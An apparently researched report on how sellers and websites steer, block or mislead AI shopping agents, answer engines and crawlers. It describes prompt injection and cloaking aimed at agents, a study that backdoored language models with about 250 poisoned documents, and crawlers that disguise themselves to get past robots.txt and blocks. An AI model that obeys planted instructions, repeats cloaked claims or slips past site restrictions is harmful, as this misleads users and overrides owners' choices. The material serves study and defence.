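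Patterns across many pages may reveal more than any single page. Liu and colleagues suggest looking for accounts that suddenly change subject, near-identical posts that appear on several platforms within minutes, and new pages that engines cite almost immediately. Outsiders can do some of this checking by asking several engines the same questions every day and recording which sites they cite. Wen and colleagues estimate that such an audit would cost between $50 and $300. It could show that a brand had suddenly started appearing across the engines' answers, though someone would still have to find out why.

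## How do sellers steer agents that shop?

A shopping agent can buy a product itself, whereas an answer engine only recommends one and leaves the purchase to a person. Sellers steer shopping agents through a listing's price, wording and reviews. The shop that hosts the listing has more control, because it decides the order of the products and which ones get a badge. It can also refuse to serve agents.

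### What the agent sees

Comet, a web browser made by the AI company Perplexity, has an assistant that can shop for its user. According to Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, the assistant takes screenshots of the page on the user's computer and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the site. Other agents read the page's text or code. An agent can also skip the page and use a data feed, a structured list of products with their prices and ratings. A good photograph may help a seller with an agent that looks at screenshots, but it has no effect on one that reads a text feed.

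In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built a mock shop to find out which features change an agent's choice. The agent received a screenshot of eight products in two rows of four and had to buy one that would suit a typical person. The products came from real Amazon listings in eight categories, from toothpaste to washing machines. For each category, the researchers made 500 versions of the page and randomly varied the positions, badges, prices, ratings and review counts, so good products were no more likely than bad ones to get a good position.

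The researchers fitted a conditional logit, a standard statistical model of choice that gives each feature a weight β. Adding the feature multiplies the odds that the agent will choose the product by e^β. For Claude Sonnet 4, an "Overall Pick" badge from the shop had a weight of 1.06, which multiplies the odds by about 2.9. The badge would raise a product's chance of being chosen from 10% (odds of 1 to 9) to 24% (odds of 2.9 to 9).

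The table applies the fitted weights to a product that starts at 10%, making one change at a time.

| Change to the listing | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price cut by 10% | 11.6% | 11.6% | 12.3% |
| Twice as many reviews | 12.9% | 15.6% | 13.6% |
| Rating 0.1 stars higher | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |
| Moved from the bottom row to the top | 27.4% | 24.0% | 13.5% |
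| "Overall Pick" badge | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
| "Sponsored" label | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |

The shop controls a product's row and badge, which usually matter much more than the price the seller sets. The "Sponsored" label reduces sales slightly, but sellers normally get a better position with it. By the same calculation, a sponsored place in the top row would raise the product's share of sales from 10% to about 25% with Claude Sonnet 4 and 20% with GPT-4.1, but only to 11% with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

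No single position suits every agent. GPT-4.1 strongly favoured the first column, Claude Sonnet 4 the two middle ones and Gemini 2.5 Flash the two on the right. Order and badges still mattered when the researchers replaced the screenshot with a ranked text feed, so the way models process images can't be the whole explanation. Telling the agent to ignore position made little difference, but also telling it to prioritize price made it more sensitive to price and weakened the badge's effect.

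Human shoppers also favour products near the top and products with badges. The agents' response to price was close to typical estimates for people. A 1% price rise reduced sales of a product with a small market share by roughly 1.6% to 2.2%. *Does Rank Still Matter?* (Wadi and Ma, 2026) compared 7,000 shopping sessions by five language models with field data on people. These agents searched more widely than people, and a low rank reduced a listing's chance of being inspected by less. Unlike people, they were least likely to inspect listings in the middle.

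### What one sentence is worth

A seller who can't get a better position can still add a sentence to the description. Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, measured the value of such sentences in money. They showed an agent two products with the same price, rating and specifications, but added a sentence to one product's description. They raised that product's price until the agent chose it only half the time. They call this price increase the sentence's price-equivalent.

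The table shows price-equivalents for headphones, as a percentage of the price. When two identical products differed in price by 10%, all four models almost always rejected the more expensive one. The model Jev outputs a probability for each option instead of text.

| Sentence added to the listing | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet | Llama-3.3-70B | Jev |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A popular choice | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.5 |
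| Best-selling model, over 10,000 customers | 12.9 | 1.8 | 13.4 | 2.0 |
| #1 best-selling model, over 100,000 customers | 21.4 | 8.0 | 15.1 | 15.4 |
| Recommended by audio experts | 19.8 | 1.6 | 14.0 | 1.5 |
| Only a few left in stock | 1.6 | 0 or less | 0 | 0.3 |
| 9 out of 10 buyers keep it | 22.3 | 7.6 | 0 | 0 |

With GPT-4o, the claim of 10,000 customers was worth about $17 on a $130 pair of headphones. The agent couldn't check the number, so an invented one would have had the same effect. Endorsements had less effect on agents when they didn't fit the product. When the researchers put the line about audio experts on a coffee machine, its value to GPT-4o fell to 1.9%, compared with 21.6% for a version that fitted the product.

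The last row compares two ways of stating the same fact in a listing, that 9 out of 10 buyers keep the product or that 1 out of 10 returns it. GPT-4o would recommend paying 22% more for the product with the first wording, while Llama-3.3-70B and Jev would not recommend paying anything extra.

Wording that gets an agent to choose a product at equal prices may not let the seller charge much more for it. When prices were equal, GPT-4o chose the product described as low in stock 95% of the time and the one described as one that buyers keep 72% of the time. But it stopped choosing the low-stock product once it cost over 1.6% more.

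Price-equivalents also depend on how strongly a model responds to price. Nova Micro, a small Amazon model, chose the more expensive of two identical products 44% of the time when the difference was 10%, so a person who shopped with it could overpay without any persuasion from the seller. It kept choosing the best-seller even when that product cost more than twice as much as the other.

The mock shop of Allouah and colleagues implies much larger premiums. With Claude Sonnet 4, a seller with the "Overall Pick" badge could charge 92% more without losing sales. In the other experiment, the products were otherwise identical, so a price difference was hard to overlook, but the mock shop's eight products differed in many ways, as products in real shops tend to. However, the researchers tested only modest price changes, so the 92% figure is probably an extrapolation.

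Allouah and colleagues also had a language model rewrite one product's description to appeal to the buying agent, without inventing features. They gave it the page and each product's sales, then reran the same 200 trials with the new text. The product's share of sales rose by an average of 2.7 percentage points with Claude Sonnet 4, 5.6 with GPT-4.1 and 4.8 with Gemini 2.5 Flash. Most rewrites made no clear difference, but 6 of the 24 produced large gains, up to 23.6 points for a phone cover.

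### Tricks for people and tricks for machines

A real discount or a clearer description can help the buyer, whether a person or an agent reads it. Other sales techniques rely on pressure or confusion. Designers use the term "dark patterns" for interface tricks that push people towards a choice, and many shops already used them before agents arrived.

*SusBench* (2025) tested agents on 313 tasks on 55 live websites, using injected code to add dark patterns to the pages. Like people, the agents were especially vulnerable to preselection, trick wording and hidden information. With preselection, a shop might tick the box for extra insurance in advance. Trick wording might make a shopper tick a box to refuse something, and hidden information might be a fee in small print.

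An agent can buy the right kettle and still leave an unwanted warranty in the basket. A test that counts only completed tasks would record this as a success. *DECEPTICON* (2025) therefore measures separately whether the agent completes the task and whether the dark pattern works. It uses dark patterns designed for people, ensures that an agent can avoid each one, and includes versions of the pages without them for comparison. *SusBench* recommends training agents to resist manipulation and follow the user's intent as well as finish the task.

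Shops often tell people that stock is running out, but this hardly works on agents. The sentence about low stock was worth no more than 2% on any of the six models that Buecheler and colleagues compared. In the mock shop, an "Only X Remaining" label had no clear effect on Claude Sonnet 4 or GPT-4.1, and it reduced sales with Gemini 2.5 Flash. Neither experiment gave people the same task, so the contrast with human shoppers comes from older research on persuasion.

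Some sellers' tricks work only on agents. Microsoft built *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), a simulated market in which agents buy and sell, to compare psychological persuasion, fake credentials and prompt injection. Fake credentials could also fool a person, but a prompt injection, such as a line telling the agent to choose this seller, would have no authority over a human shopper and would probably look suspicious.

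### Are newer agents harder to steer?

Newer models make fewer mistakes when one product is clearly the right choice. Allouah and colleagues showed agents products that were identical except that one was 1% cheaper. Claude Sonnet 3.5 failed to choose the cheaper one more than 63% of the time, and GPT-4o failed 25% of the time. GPT-4.1 missed a slightly lower price about 9% of the time. When one product instead had a rating 0.1 stars higher, GPT-4o failed to choose it 72% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4 29% and GPT-4.1 about 16%. Newer models also made almost no errors when the user specified a budget, colour or brand.

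The evidence on position is less encouraging. When Google replaced a preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, the model's position bias remained but switched from favoring the bottom row to favoring the top.

Buecheler and colleagues found smaller position effects. On models that respond strongly to price, being listed first was worth at most 3.2% of the price. But their main model, GPT-4o, is older than GPT-4.1, and the agent had only two products to compare, so the result isn't evidence that position effects have shrunk over time. A better sign of progress is that Claude Sonnet 5.5 ranked heavily optimized text last in the test by Kong and colleagues, though a different style of text might still have worked.

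### Refusing the agent

A shop can block agents, but a small seller that does so can lose sales. If the Birch hotel turned agents away, the traveller's agent would book the Alder. A large marketplace risks less, and its block also covers the independent sellers on its site, who may have wanted the sale.

Amazon first tried to keep an agent out through the courts. It sued Perplexity in November 2025, alleging that Perplexity's agent, Comet, accessed its site without authorization. A federal district court found strong evidence that Perplexity had entered customers' password-protected accounts without Amazon's permission, according to The Fashion Law's *Can Companies Use Anti-Hacking Laws to Stop AI Shopping Agents?* In March 2026, the court issued a preliminary (temporary) injunction against Perplexity. By early April the order was on hold while Perplexity appealed, as Law360's *Court Stays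 Perplexity AI Agent Injunction After 9th Circuit Order* (2026) reports.

A 2016 precedent supported Amazon. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) describes the case, which was between Facebook and Power Ventures. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States, held that a platform can revoke an outside company's access even if users have given that company their passwords.

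On August 4, 2026, the same court threw out the injunction against Perplexity. It was the first federal appeals court to rule on how the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US hacking law, applies to AI agents, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026). The law covers anyone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorization. The judges held that Comet's assistant is a tool, not a person, so the user is the one accessing Amazon's computers. Amazon's claim under California law failed for the same reason.

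This reasoning depends on the fact that the Comet browser runs on the user's own computer and Perplexity's servers never connect to Amazon directly. An agent that visits the shop from its developer's servers might be treated differently.

On August 18, Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to rehear the case, according to FindLaw. The court left the ruling in place on September 10, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). The case went back to the district court, and Amazon changed its approach. Its amended complaint, filed on September 21, relies on contract law and accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals court, according to Constantin's *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (2026).

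Amazon had also just blocked Muse, Meta's AI assistant. Users who sent Muse to shop there saw a message saying that unauthorized AI agents violate Amazon's Conditions of Use, which customers accept. The Ninth Circuit's ruling limits Amazon's use of hacking law, but it doesn't prevent Amazon from blocking Muse or setting terms for its own site.

Perplexity compares its assistant to a browser that fills in a customer's address at checkout. On this view, people entitled to use an account should be able to choose the software they use to access it. Two groups of civil liberties and technology organizations supported Perplexity's appeal, in the ACLU's *Brief of Amici Curiae American Civil Liberties Union* (2026) and the EFF's *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026), which Mozilla joined. The appeals court wrote that an injunction "would impair consumer choice and needlessly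 limit development of a nascent technology," as quoted in MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban* (2026).

Amazon compares shopping agents to food delivery apps, which it says should operate openly and respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. It told reporters that Meta's Muse doesn't identify itself while browsing and appears to store customers' login details. Meta says Muse can use passwords without seeing them. Amazon also objects that agents bypass the personalized recommendations on its pages.

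The complaint about identification is stronger, since a shop can't apply its terms to visitors it doesn't recognize. But an agent that identifies itself also makes it easier for the shop to show it a different page or price. The complaint about personalization is partly about Amazon's income, because shops sell prominent places on their pages and an agent that bypasses those pages makes those places less valuable.

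### When many buyers use the same model

Shopping agents that run on the same model share its biases, whereas a sales pitch that persuades one person may annoy another. Suppose 10,000 people buy phone covers each month and 40% of them use the same agent. If a new description raises one cover's share of that agent's choices by 23.6 percentage points, the largest gain Allouah and colleagues found, its seller gains about 944 sales a month (10,000 × 0.4 × 0.236). The seller can also test descriptions in advance by running the same model on a copy of the page.

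Sellers can lose sales just as suddenly without changing anything. The Gemini update that reversed the model's preferred row also shifted sales between products. Some brands may never get a sale from agents. Among eight staplers, for instance, the three main models never chose the ones from Amazon Basics or Arrow. Claude Sonnet 4 chose one Fitbit watch 45% of the time, compared with about 25% for GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, so sales could also shift if a different agent became the most popular.

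Real demand would be less uniform than these experiments suggest. Allouah and colleagues mostly gave every agent the same general request, but real users have different budgets and preferences. Rival sellers would also respond. Buecheler and colleagues cite an earlier study in which sellers planted text that made search assistants promote their products and discredit competitors'. As more sellers did this, the assistants recommended every product less often. Each seller had a reason to join in, even though they would all have been better off if none had started.

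## How do websites guide, block or mislead crawlers?

A crawler is a program that collects web pages to build a search index, train AI models or answer a question someone has just asked. Site owners can control what a crawler finds, though not what happens to a page after it has been collected. Some only ask crawlers to stay away. Others write pages for machines, block crawlers, trap them in mazes of linked filler pages, or feed them content that misleads the models trained on it.

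### Asking crawlers to stay out

Since 1994, site owners have posted requests to crawlers in robots.txt, a text file at a fixed address on the site. Each entry names a crawler, or all crawlers, and lists the parts of the site it may or may not visit. The format became an official internet standard in 2022, but nothing forces a crawler to read the file or obey it.

Robots.txt, like the hidden line on the Birch hotel's page, is text that a site owner writes to instruct somebody else's program. Nobody treats it as an attack, because it is in plain view, it applies only to the owner's site, and crawler operators have long accepted the convention.

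AnswerIndex's *llms.txt Adoption & AI Crawler Blocking Index* (2026) checked 10,000 of the most popular websites in November 2026 and could read the robots.txt files of 6,368. Of these, 17.8% barred the crawler of Common Crawl, a non-profit whose web archive AI companies use for training, and 16.8% barred GPTBot, OpenAI's training crawler. Only 6.7% barred OpenAI's crawler for ChatGPT's search answers, which suggests that many owners who refuse training still want to appear in answers.

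News publishers are stricter. IPTC, the news industry's standards body, reports in *AI preferences and opt-out signals* that 41.3% of the sites it monitors bar Common Crawl. Some publishers now bar every bot they haven't approved. *More News Sites Default To Blocking AI Crawlers* (Southern, 2026) reported in June that Reuters and Time do this. *The Wall Street Journal* followed in November, according to *The Wall Street Journal joins a growing list of publishers disallowing bots* (Deck, 2026).

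AnswerIndex initially reported that 25.2% of sites barred GPTBot. It had counted 715 sites that blocked access to robots.txt, but under the standard, a crawler that can't get the file may assume there are no restrictions. An owner who stops bots from reading robots.txt therefore also withdraws any request in it not to crawl the site.

Asking crawlers to stay away can also reduce a site's human traffic. Researchers at Rutgers and Wharton found that news publishers who barred AI crawlers lost about 7% of their weekly traffic within six weeks, according to PPC Land (2026). The loss appeared in data on people's browsing, so the missing bots don't fully explain it.

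### Do AI crawlers obey?

For *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives*, Kim, Bock and colleagues (2025) ran a controlled test on one of their university's websites. They posted four versions of robots.txt for two weeks each. The first restricted almost nothing. In the second, they asked bots to wait 30 seconds between pages. The third limited most bots to a single folder, and the fourth barred most bots from the whole site.

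Average compliance fell from 62% for the delay to 31% for the single folder and 26% for the full ban. The delay figure overstates the rule's effect, because many bots were already that slow before the site requested a delay. The table gives the percentage of each bot's requests that followed the two stricter rules. Requests for robots.txt always counted as compliant.

| Bot | Operator | Promised to obey? | One folder only | Full ban |
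|---|---|---|---|---|
| ClaudeBot | Anthropic | Yes | 100 | 100 |
| Amazonbot | Amazon | Yes | 100 | 100 |
| GPTBot | OpenAI | Yes | 31 | 100 |
| ChatGPT-User | OpenAI | Yes | 13 | 100 |
| PerplexityBot | Perplexity | No | 90 | 20 |
| Applebot | Apple | Yes | 44 | 4 |
| Bytespider | ByteDance | No | 0 | 3 |
| HeadlessChrome | Unknown | Unknown | 28 | 1 |

A promise to obey robots.txt did not reliably predict whether a bot obeyed it. Some of the violations may have come from impostors, since any program can call itself Applebot. Bots can also break a new rule because they haven't seen it yet. On three other sites, fewer than 40% of AI assistants and AI search crawlers checked robots.txt at least once a week, whereas Google recommends checking every 24 hours.

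The data come from early 2025, and the rules have since changed for bots that fetch a page when a user's question calls for it. In December 2025, OpenAI removed its promise that one such bot, ChatGPT-User, would follow robots.txt. OpenAI now states in its documentation that the rules may not apply because a user started the request. Perplexity takes the same view of its own page fetcher, and Google states in its documentation that such fetchers generally ignore the file. Anthropic says all three of its bots follow robots.txt.

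This disagreement affects how to read the figures from TollBit, a company that monitors bots and sells publishers a way to charge bots for access. TollBit's *State of the AI Bots* (2025) reports that 13.26% of AI bot requests went against robots.txt in the second quarter of 2025, up from 3.3% earlier. By the fourth quarter the figure was 30%, according to Digiday. TollBit counts every request for a forbidden page, whatever the operator's policy. The count therefore rises when site owners forbid more pages, even if the bots' behavior stays the same, so the trend alone doesn't show that crawlers have become less compliant.

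In the first half of 2026, about 15% of the AI page fetchers that TollBit identified on European sites reached forbidden pages. ChatGPT-User did so on nearly half of the sites whose rules named it. Newer fetchers had fewer violations, but PPC Land points out that few European sites had rules naming them, so they had fewer rules to break.

A low share of requests for robots.txt is weak evidence that crawlers ignore the file, because a crawler can read it once and then fetch thousands of pages. *Four AI firms back training opt-out token, but enforcement remains voluntary* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports data from the monitoring firm ScalePost on crawlers from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. These crawlers made about a billion requests to more than 50 publisher properties in 30 days, and only 0.15% were for robots.txt. That is still about 1.5 million requests for the file, or an average of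 up to 1,000 a day per property.

### Saying how a page may be used

robots.txt covers whether a crawler may collect a page, not what its operator may do with the page afterwards. An owner who welcomes search but objects to training has to find out which crawlers do what and list each one, and has no good option when one crawler does both.

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, set up the AIPREF Working Group on this problem about two years ago. IETF's *AI Preference Attachment* (2025) proposes keeping the existing rules for collecting pages and adding separate rules for using those pages. The group failed to reach consensus in a formal last call, and in March 2026 its chairs urged members to cut the contentious terms. IETF's *AI Preferences (aipref)* lists August 2026 as the target for proposed standards, but that month's draft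 of Keller and Thomson's *AI Preference Vocabulary* (2026) still carried a notice that its contents did not reflect consensus.

Cooper (2026) writes in *What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means* that the group has nearly agreed on how to define AI training and search. It is still arguing about the use of pages to answer live questions, which takes readers away from many publishers.

In *Machine-Readable Training Preference Signal* (October 30, 2026), Anthropic's Kevin Kelley proposes an ordinary robots.txt entry addressed to a name that stands for AI training rather than for any one crawler. Many crawlers could read it with their existing software, and website owners would no longer have to keep a list of bots up to date. Anthropic is introducing support now, OpenAI plans to follow within months, and Google plans to in 2027. Microsoft supports it and also lets publishers object to live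 retrieval. Meta has made no commitment.

The proposal has no formal standing at the IETF, but Cooper thinks that adoption by the four largest search and AI providers could make it the standard in practice. She objects that it has no matching entry for search. Google and Microsoft run almost all of the web search market and could have given owners an easy way to allow search while refusing training. Paul Bannister of the media company Raptive calls the proposal "window dressing" because the companies haven't promised to stop buying data from other scrapers. An owner could opt out of training by OpenAI's crawler, and the site's content could still end up in OpenAI's data through a supplier.

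Some companies have introduced their own schemes without waiting for the IETF. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for more than 20% of web domains, adds a line with the owner's preferences about search, AI input and training to the robots.txt files it manages (*AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO*, 2026). Really Simple Licensing, which a group of publishers and platforms launched in September 2025, lets an owner link from robots.txt to licence terms, including a price. A crawler that ignores robots.txt will also ignore these terms. These signals may have more effect in Europe, where companies that signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI have committed to follow machine-readable preferences.

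### Guides that few machines read

Some website owners want AI systems to visit and want to guide them through the site. In 2024, the AI researcher Jeremy Howard proposed llms.txt, a file with a short summary of a site and annotated links to its most important pages. A language model could read this instead of working through the site's code.

About 11% of the most popular sites now publish an llms.txt file, by AnswerIndex's count, but few of these files are read. *We Analyzed 137K Sites* (Linehan, 2026) examined domains that use the analytics tools of Linehan's employer, Ahrefs. Of the roughly 38,000 domains with an llms.txt file, 97% received no request for it in May 2026. AI bots sent about a fifth of the requests that the other domains received, and bots that fetch pages for AI search sent only 1.1%. No AI bot requested the file from sites that didn't have one. Anthropic's coding agent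 was among the most frequent readers, which fits a remark by Google's John Mueller that the file mostly helps coding tools read software documentation.

Many website owners may not know that they have published an llms.txt file. Common Crawl's *A Content Analysis of llms.txt Files from the July 2026 Crawl Archive* (2026) examined 584,107 files and found that 68% came from templates. The website builder Wix alone produced 41%. Almost a quarter contained no links, although the format is meant to provide a list of them.

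Other site owners have mistaken llms.txt for a way to keep crawlers out. Common Crawl found 32 files that denied access to its crawler, but none of the 31 sites whose robots.txt it could check blocked the crawler there. Only four of the half-million files contained attempts to override a model's instructions, and all four looked like jokes or security tests.

### Pages that only machines see

In mid-2026, Time began making text-only copies of its web pages for AI systems, then started selling ads in them. The ads are questions and answers about a brand, labeled "sponsored content", and the first buyers included Ally Bank, according to Digiday's *Time has started serving ads to AI agents*. Time hopes that answer engines will repeat the text to people.

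Time's chief operating officer, Mark Howard, has also described a product only for machines, which Time would never put on the web, and called it "just marketing to the bots." *Marketing to the machines* (Purcell, 2026) quotes and attacks this remark, which Howard made in an interview with Press Gazette. The magazine Purcell runs also serves text-only pages to crawlers, which he says took an afternoon to switch on. He accepts giving machines and people the same article in two formats, but objects to content that no reader ever sees. He regards that as cloaking, which means showing a machine something different from what a human visitor gets. Google has penalized sites for cloaking since the early 2000s.

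Time's "sponsored content" label should make its ads more honest than a paid forum post that hides its sponsor, but the label can be lost when a system retrieves only part of an ad. API Evangelist (2026) points out that the label sits at the top of a long block of text, and retrieval systems usually cut pages into pieces. If a system cuts an ad into ten pieces, nine of them contain the advertiser's claims and Time's name but no label. Repeating the label in every answer would fix most of the problem.

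Nobody has shown that the ads work. Mobian, the company that produces them, measures success by asking AI search engines the same questions that appear in the ads. This is about the most favourable test possible, because real users will rarely use the advertiser's wording. AI companies could also decide to give such pages less weight, as search engines did with earlier tricks.

### Blocking and trapping crawlers

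If crawlers ignore robots.txt, website owners can have their servers refuse the crawlers' requests. The local newsroom in *AI bots ignored our “do not enter” sign* (Nakashima, 2026) did this after bots disregarded its robots.txt file. Blocking doesn't require the crawler's cooperation, but the server has to recognize the crawler, which can imitate an ordinary browser or switch to a new network address. Puzzles that ask visitors to prove they are human annoy people and no longer stop capable AI systems.

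Cloudflare can compare traffic across millions of sites, which makes it easier to spot crawlers that disguise themselves. It announced that from September 15, 2026, it would block training crawlers and live agents by default on new customers' pages that carry ads, but still allow search crawlers. A crawler used for both search and training would be blocked wherever training crawlers are. Googlebot is used for both, so an owner who blocks training would also block Googlebot, unless they opt out, and risk losing visitors from Google.

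When a site refuses a crawler, the operator also learns that the bot has been noticed and can change its disguise. Cloudflare's AI Labyrinth, introduced in March 2025, avoids giving this warning. It adds links that people can't see to a customer's pages, and a suspected scraper that follows them wastes time on a series of AI-generated pages. A person would be very unlikely to go several links deep, so Cloudflare can use such visits to identify more bots. The pages contain real scientific facts unrelated to the site. Cloudflare says it chose accurate material to avoid spreading misinformation.

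Nepenthes is a tarpit, a program that keeps a crawler busy with an endless supply of slow-loading pages that link only to one another. An independent developer released it under a pseudonym in January 2025. It can also fill the pages with nonsense to try to spoil a model's training data. The developer warns that Nepenthes can't tell search crawlers from AI crawlers, so a site that uses it will probably disappear from search results. Site owners can reduce this risk by listing the tarpit as forbidden in robots.txt, so that only crawlers that ignore the file enter it.

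Evidence that tarpits work comes mostly from the people who build them. The developer of a similar tool, Iocaine, told Ars Technica that it had eliminated about 94% of the bot traffic to his site. That is useful for one server, but it doesn't show that tarpits harm AI companies. If a tarpit takes 10 seconds to deliver each page and a crawler gives up on any site after 10,000 pages, the tarpit will hold the crawler for about 28 hours, but a large operator fetches from thousands of other sites in the meantime. AI companies can also remove the nonsense from their training data fairly easily, since they already filter out badly written text.

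### Planting content to prove copying

In a lawsuit filed against Perplexity in October 2025, Reddit said it had tested the company with a post that only Google's search crawler could reach. Within hours, according to Reddit, Perplexity's answer engine could reproduce its contents. Reddit concluded that Perplexity was getting Reddit content from scraped Google results, and it also sued three companies it accused of doing the scraping. Perplexity replied that it summarizes and cites Reddit discussions but does not train models on them.

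That August, Cloudflare had set a different trap for Perplexity by creating new websites that no search engine had indexed and barring all bots in robots.txt. When Cloudflare asked Perplexity about the sites, Perplexity answered with details from them. Cloudflare reported that when it blocked Perplexity's declared crawler, a program posing as an ordinary Chrome browser visited instead. Perplexity said Cloudflare had wrongly attributed another company's traffic to it. ChatGPT obeyed robots.txt in the same test, but OpenAI later changed its policy on user requests.

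A planted entry is strong evidence of copying because coincidence can't explain a match. It harms almost nobody if only the suspect will ever look for it. But it doesn't prove that the copying was illegal. The lyrics site Genius hid a pattern of straight and curly apostrophes in its texts and found the same pattern on Google. Genius sued and lost because it didn't own the lyrics and the courts held that copyright law overrode its contract claim.

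Copying for training is harder to detect than copying for answers. In *Copyright Traps for Large Language Models*, Meeus and colleagues (2024) inserted made-up sequences into the training data of a model with 1.3 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns. They then tested whether those sequences were unusually predictable to the model. Medium-length sequences repeated 100 times could not be detected. Long ones repeated 1,000 times could be, but far from perfectly. A blogger would struggle to hide that much repetition, especially since AI companies routinely delete duplicates.

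### Altering pictures to protect artists

Artists can't easily keep their pictures off the web, because they need customers to see them. In 2023, researchers at the University of Chicago released Glaze, which changes a picture's pixels so slightly that people barely notice. An image model converts pictures into lists of numbers that represent their content and style. Glaze picks changes that move those numbers towards another style, so a charcoal portrait's numbers might resemble those of an abstract painting. A model trained on these altered pictures will imitate the artist's style poorly.

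The same laboratory's Nightshade, released in January 2024, is more aggressive. It can alter a picture captioned "dog," for example, so that a model registers a cat. A model trained on enough of these pictures starts drawing cats when people ask for dogs. In the laboratory's tests, fewer than 100 altered images could corrupt a concept such as "dog" in Stable Diffusion XL, a widely used image generator. So few were enough because even a huge collection of images contains relatively few examples of most concepts.

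Later research found Glaze and Nightshade easier to defeat than artists had hoped. *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI* (Hönig, Rando and colleagues, 2024) showed that simple steps, such as adding noise and then enlarging the picture with ordinary software, removed much of the protection that Glaze and two similar tools provide. In 2025, a program called LightShed detected Nightshade's changes with 99.98% accuracy and could largely remove them.

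Artists are at a disadvantage because they have to publish first. Anyone who copied an altered picture in 2023 can wait for a tool that removes the alterations, and a better version of Glaze can't protect copies already taken. Nightshade's developers argue that the tool only needs to make using unlicensed pictures expensive enough that buying a licence becomes attractive. Detection could help an artist who just wants to be left out of training data, if the company discards altered pictures instead of cleaning them.

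### Can 250 pages sabotage a language model?

In October 2025, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that about 250 planted documents could give a language model a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular phrase sets off. In this case, the phrase made the model produce gibberish. The researchers trained models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The largest was trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest, yet 250 documents worked on all of them, while 100 did not work reliably. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

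The formula for collective action by Hardt and colleagues suggests why an attacker may not need a fixed share of the data, which many people had assumed was necessary. The formula subtracts the term ((1 − α)/α) · ξ, which is the number of ordinary records that carry the signal divided by the number of planted ones. If the signal is a phrase that appears nowhere else, the term is zero however large the dataset is. If 250 documents are planted and 250 ordinary ones also contain the phrase, the term is 1 and the guarantee of success disappears. The formula describes an idealized classifier, so it is only a rough guide to language models.

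For the same reason, the result offers little to ordinary site owners who want to protest. The model produces gibberish only when someone types the phrase, so it works normally for everyone else and the company loses nothing. To make a protest that people would notice, site owners would have to change how the model responds to common words, and their planted pages would then compete with everything else written on the subject.

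An owner would also have to get the pages into the training data. The researchers added their documents directly, whereas AI companies choose their sources and filter out duplicates and nonsense. The study doesn't show whether 250 documents would be enough for much larger models or for more complicated behaviour. Its results are more worrying when applied to a skilled attacker, who could disguise the documents and train the model to do something more harmful than produce gibberish.

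### Does the Pravda network groom chatbots?

The Pravda network is a group of well over a hundred websites that republish Russian state media and pro-Kremlin social media posts in dozens of languages. The French agency Viginum exposed it in February 2024. The sites have few human readers, yet the American Sunlight Project, a research group, estimated that they publish at least 3.6 million articles a year. The group suggested that the articles were really meant for AI systems, and called the practice "LLM grooming."

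In March 2025, NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, tested ten leading chatbots on 15 false stories that the Pravda network had spread. The chatbots repeated the stories in 33% of their answers, and some of the answers linked directly to Pravda sites.

A study by Alyukov and colleagues (2025) in the *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review* found very different results. They put 13 questions to four chatbots from different locations. Only 5% of the answers repeated disinformation, and 8% referred to Pravda sites, often to call the claim disputed. Most of these references appeared in answers to questions that reputable outlets had covered little. The researchers concluded that the network fills gaps in the available information, and found little evidence that it had groomed the models.

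Much of the difference comes from the questions. NewsGuard started from stories it knew the network had promoted, and some of its prompts assumed the story was true or asked the chatbot to write it up as an article. Its 33% therefore measures how chatbots handle the network's own material, not how often an ordinary user will encounter it. Thirteen questions are also too few to establish how often that happens.

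Neither study can show whether a false claim came from a model's training data or from web search. If the network had groomed a model through its training data, the model should repeat the claims with web search switched off. If the model is filling gaps in coverage with search results, the claims should mostly vanish without search, and also once a reliable article appears. Guerra and colleagues got invented claims into AI answers by choosing subjects with little coverage, which shows that filling gaps is enough to produce such answers. No comparable experiment shows that the network has changed a model's answers through training. The 250-document result isn't a substitute, since stories about the war in Ukraine compete with a great deal of other reporting.

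Blocking by reputable publishers may widen the gaps. *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO* cites a comparison by Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao, who found that reputable news sites restrict AI agents far more often than misinformation sites do. Each publisher has good reasons to refuse, but an answer engine that respects these restrictions has fewer reliable sources to choose from, while the Pravda sites remain open to it.

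### Showing agents a different page

Some websites, unlike the Pravda sites, show different content to different visitors, a practice called cloaking. The server uses a visitor's stated name, network address or behavior to guess what kind of visitor it is, then sends a matching version of the page. In October 2025, the security company SPLX built a website for a fictional designer. People saw an ordinary portfolio, while AI agents received a page of damaging claims about her and repeated them as fact.

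Cloaked false content is harder to notice than other false content. A user who distrusts an answer can click on its source, but the server will show them the harmless version. Other readers can't report the false page, because they never see it. By contrast, anyone could read the planted articles in earlier experiments.

An agent's developer can fetch a page again while posing as an ordinary browser and compare the two copies. Differences alone prove little, since sites also vary their pages by country, login and time of day, and Time's text-only copies would differ in format from the originals. The developer has to look for claims that appear in only one version. Posing as a browser also means hiding that the visitor is an agent, which Cloudflare and Reddit complained about, and a site that blocks unidentified bots may refuse the second visit.

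## When do people write instructions for other people's agents?

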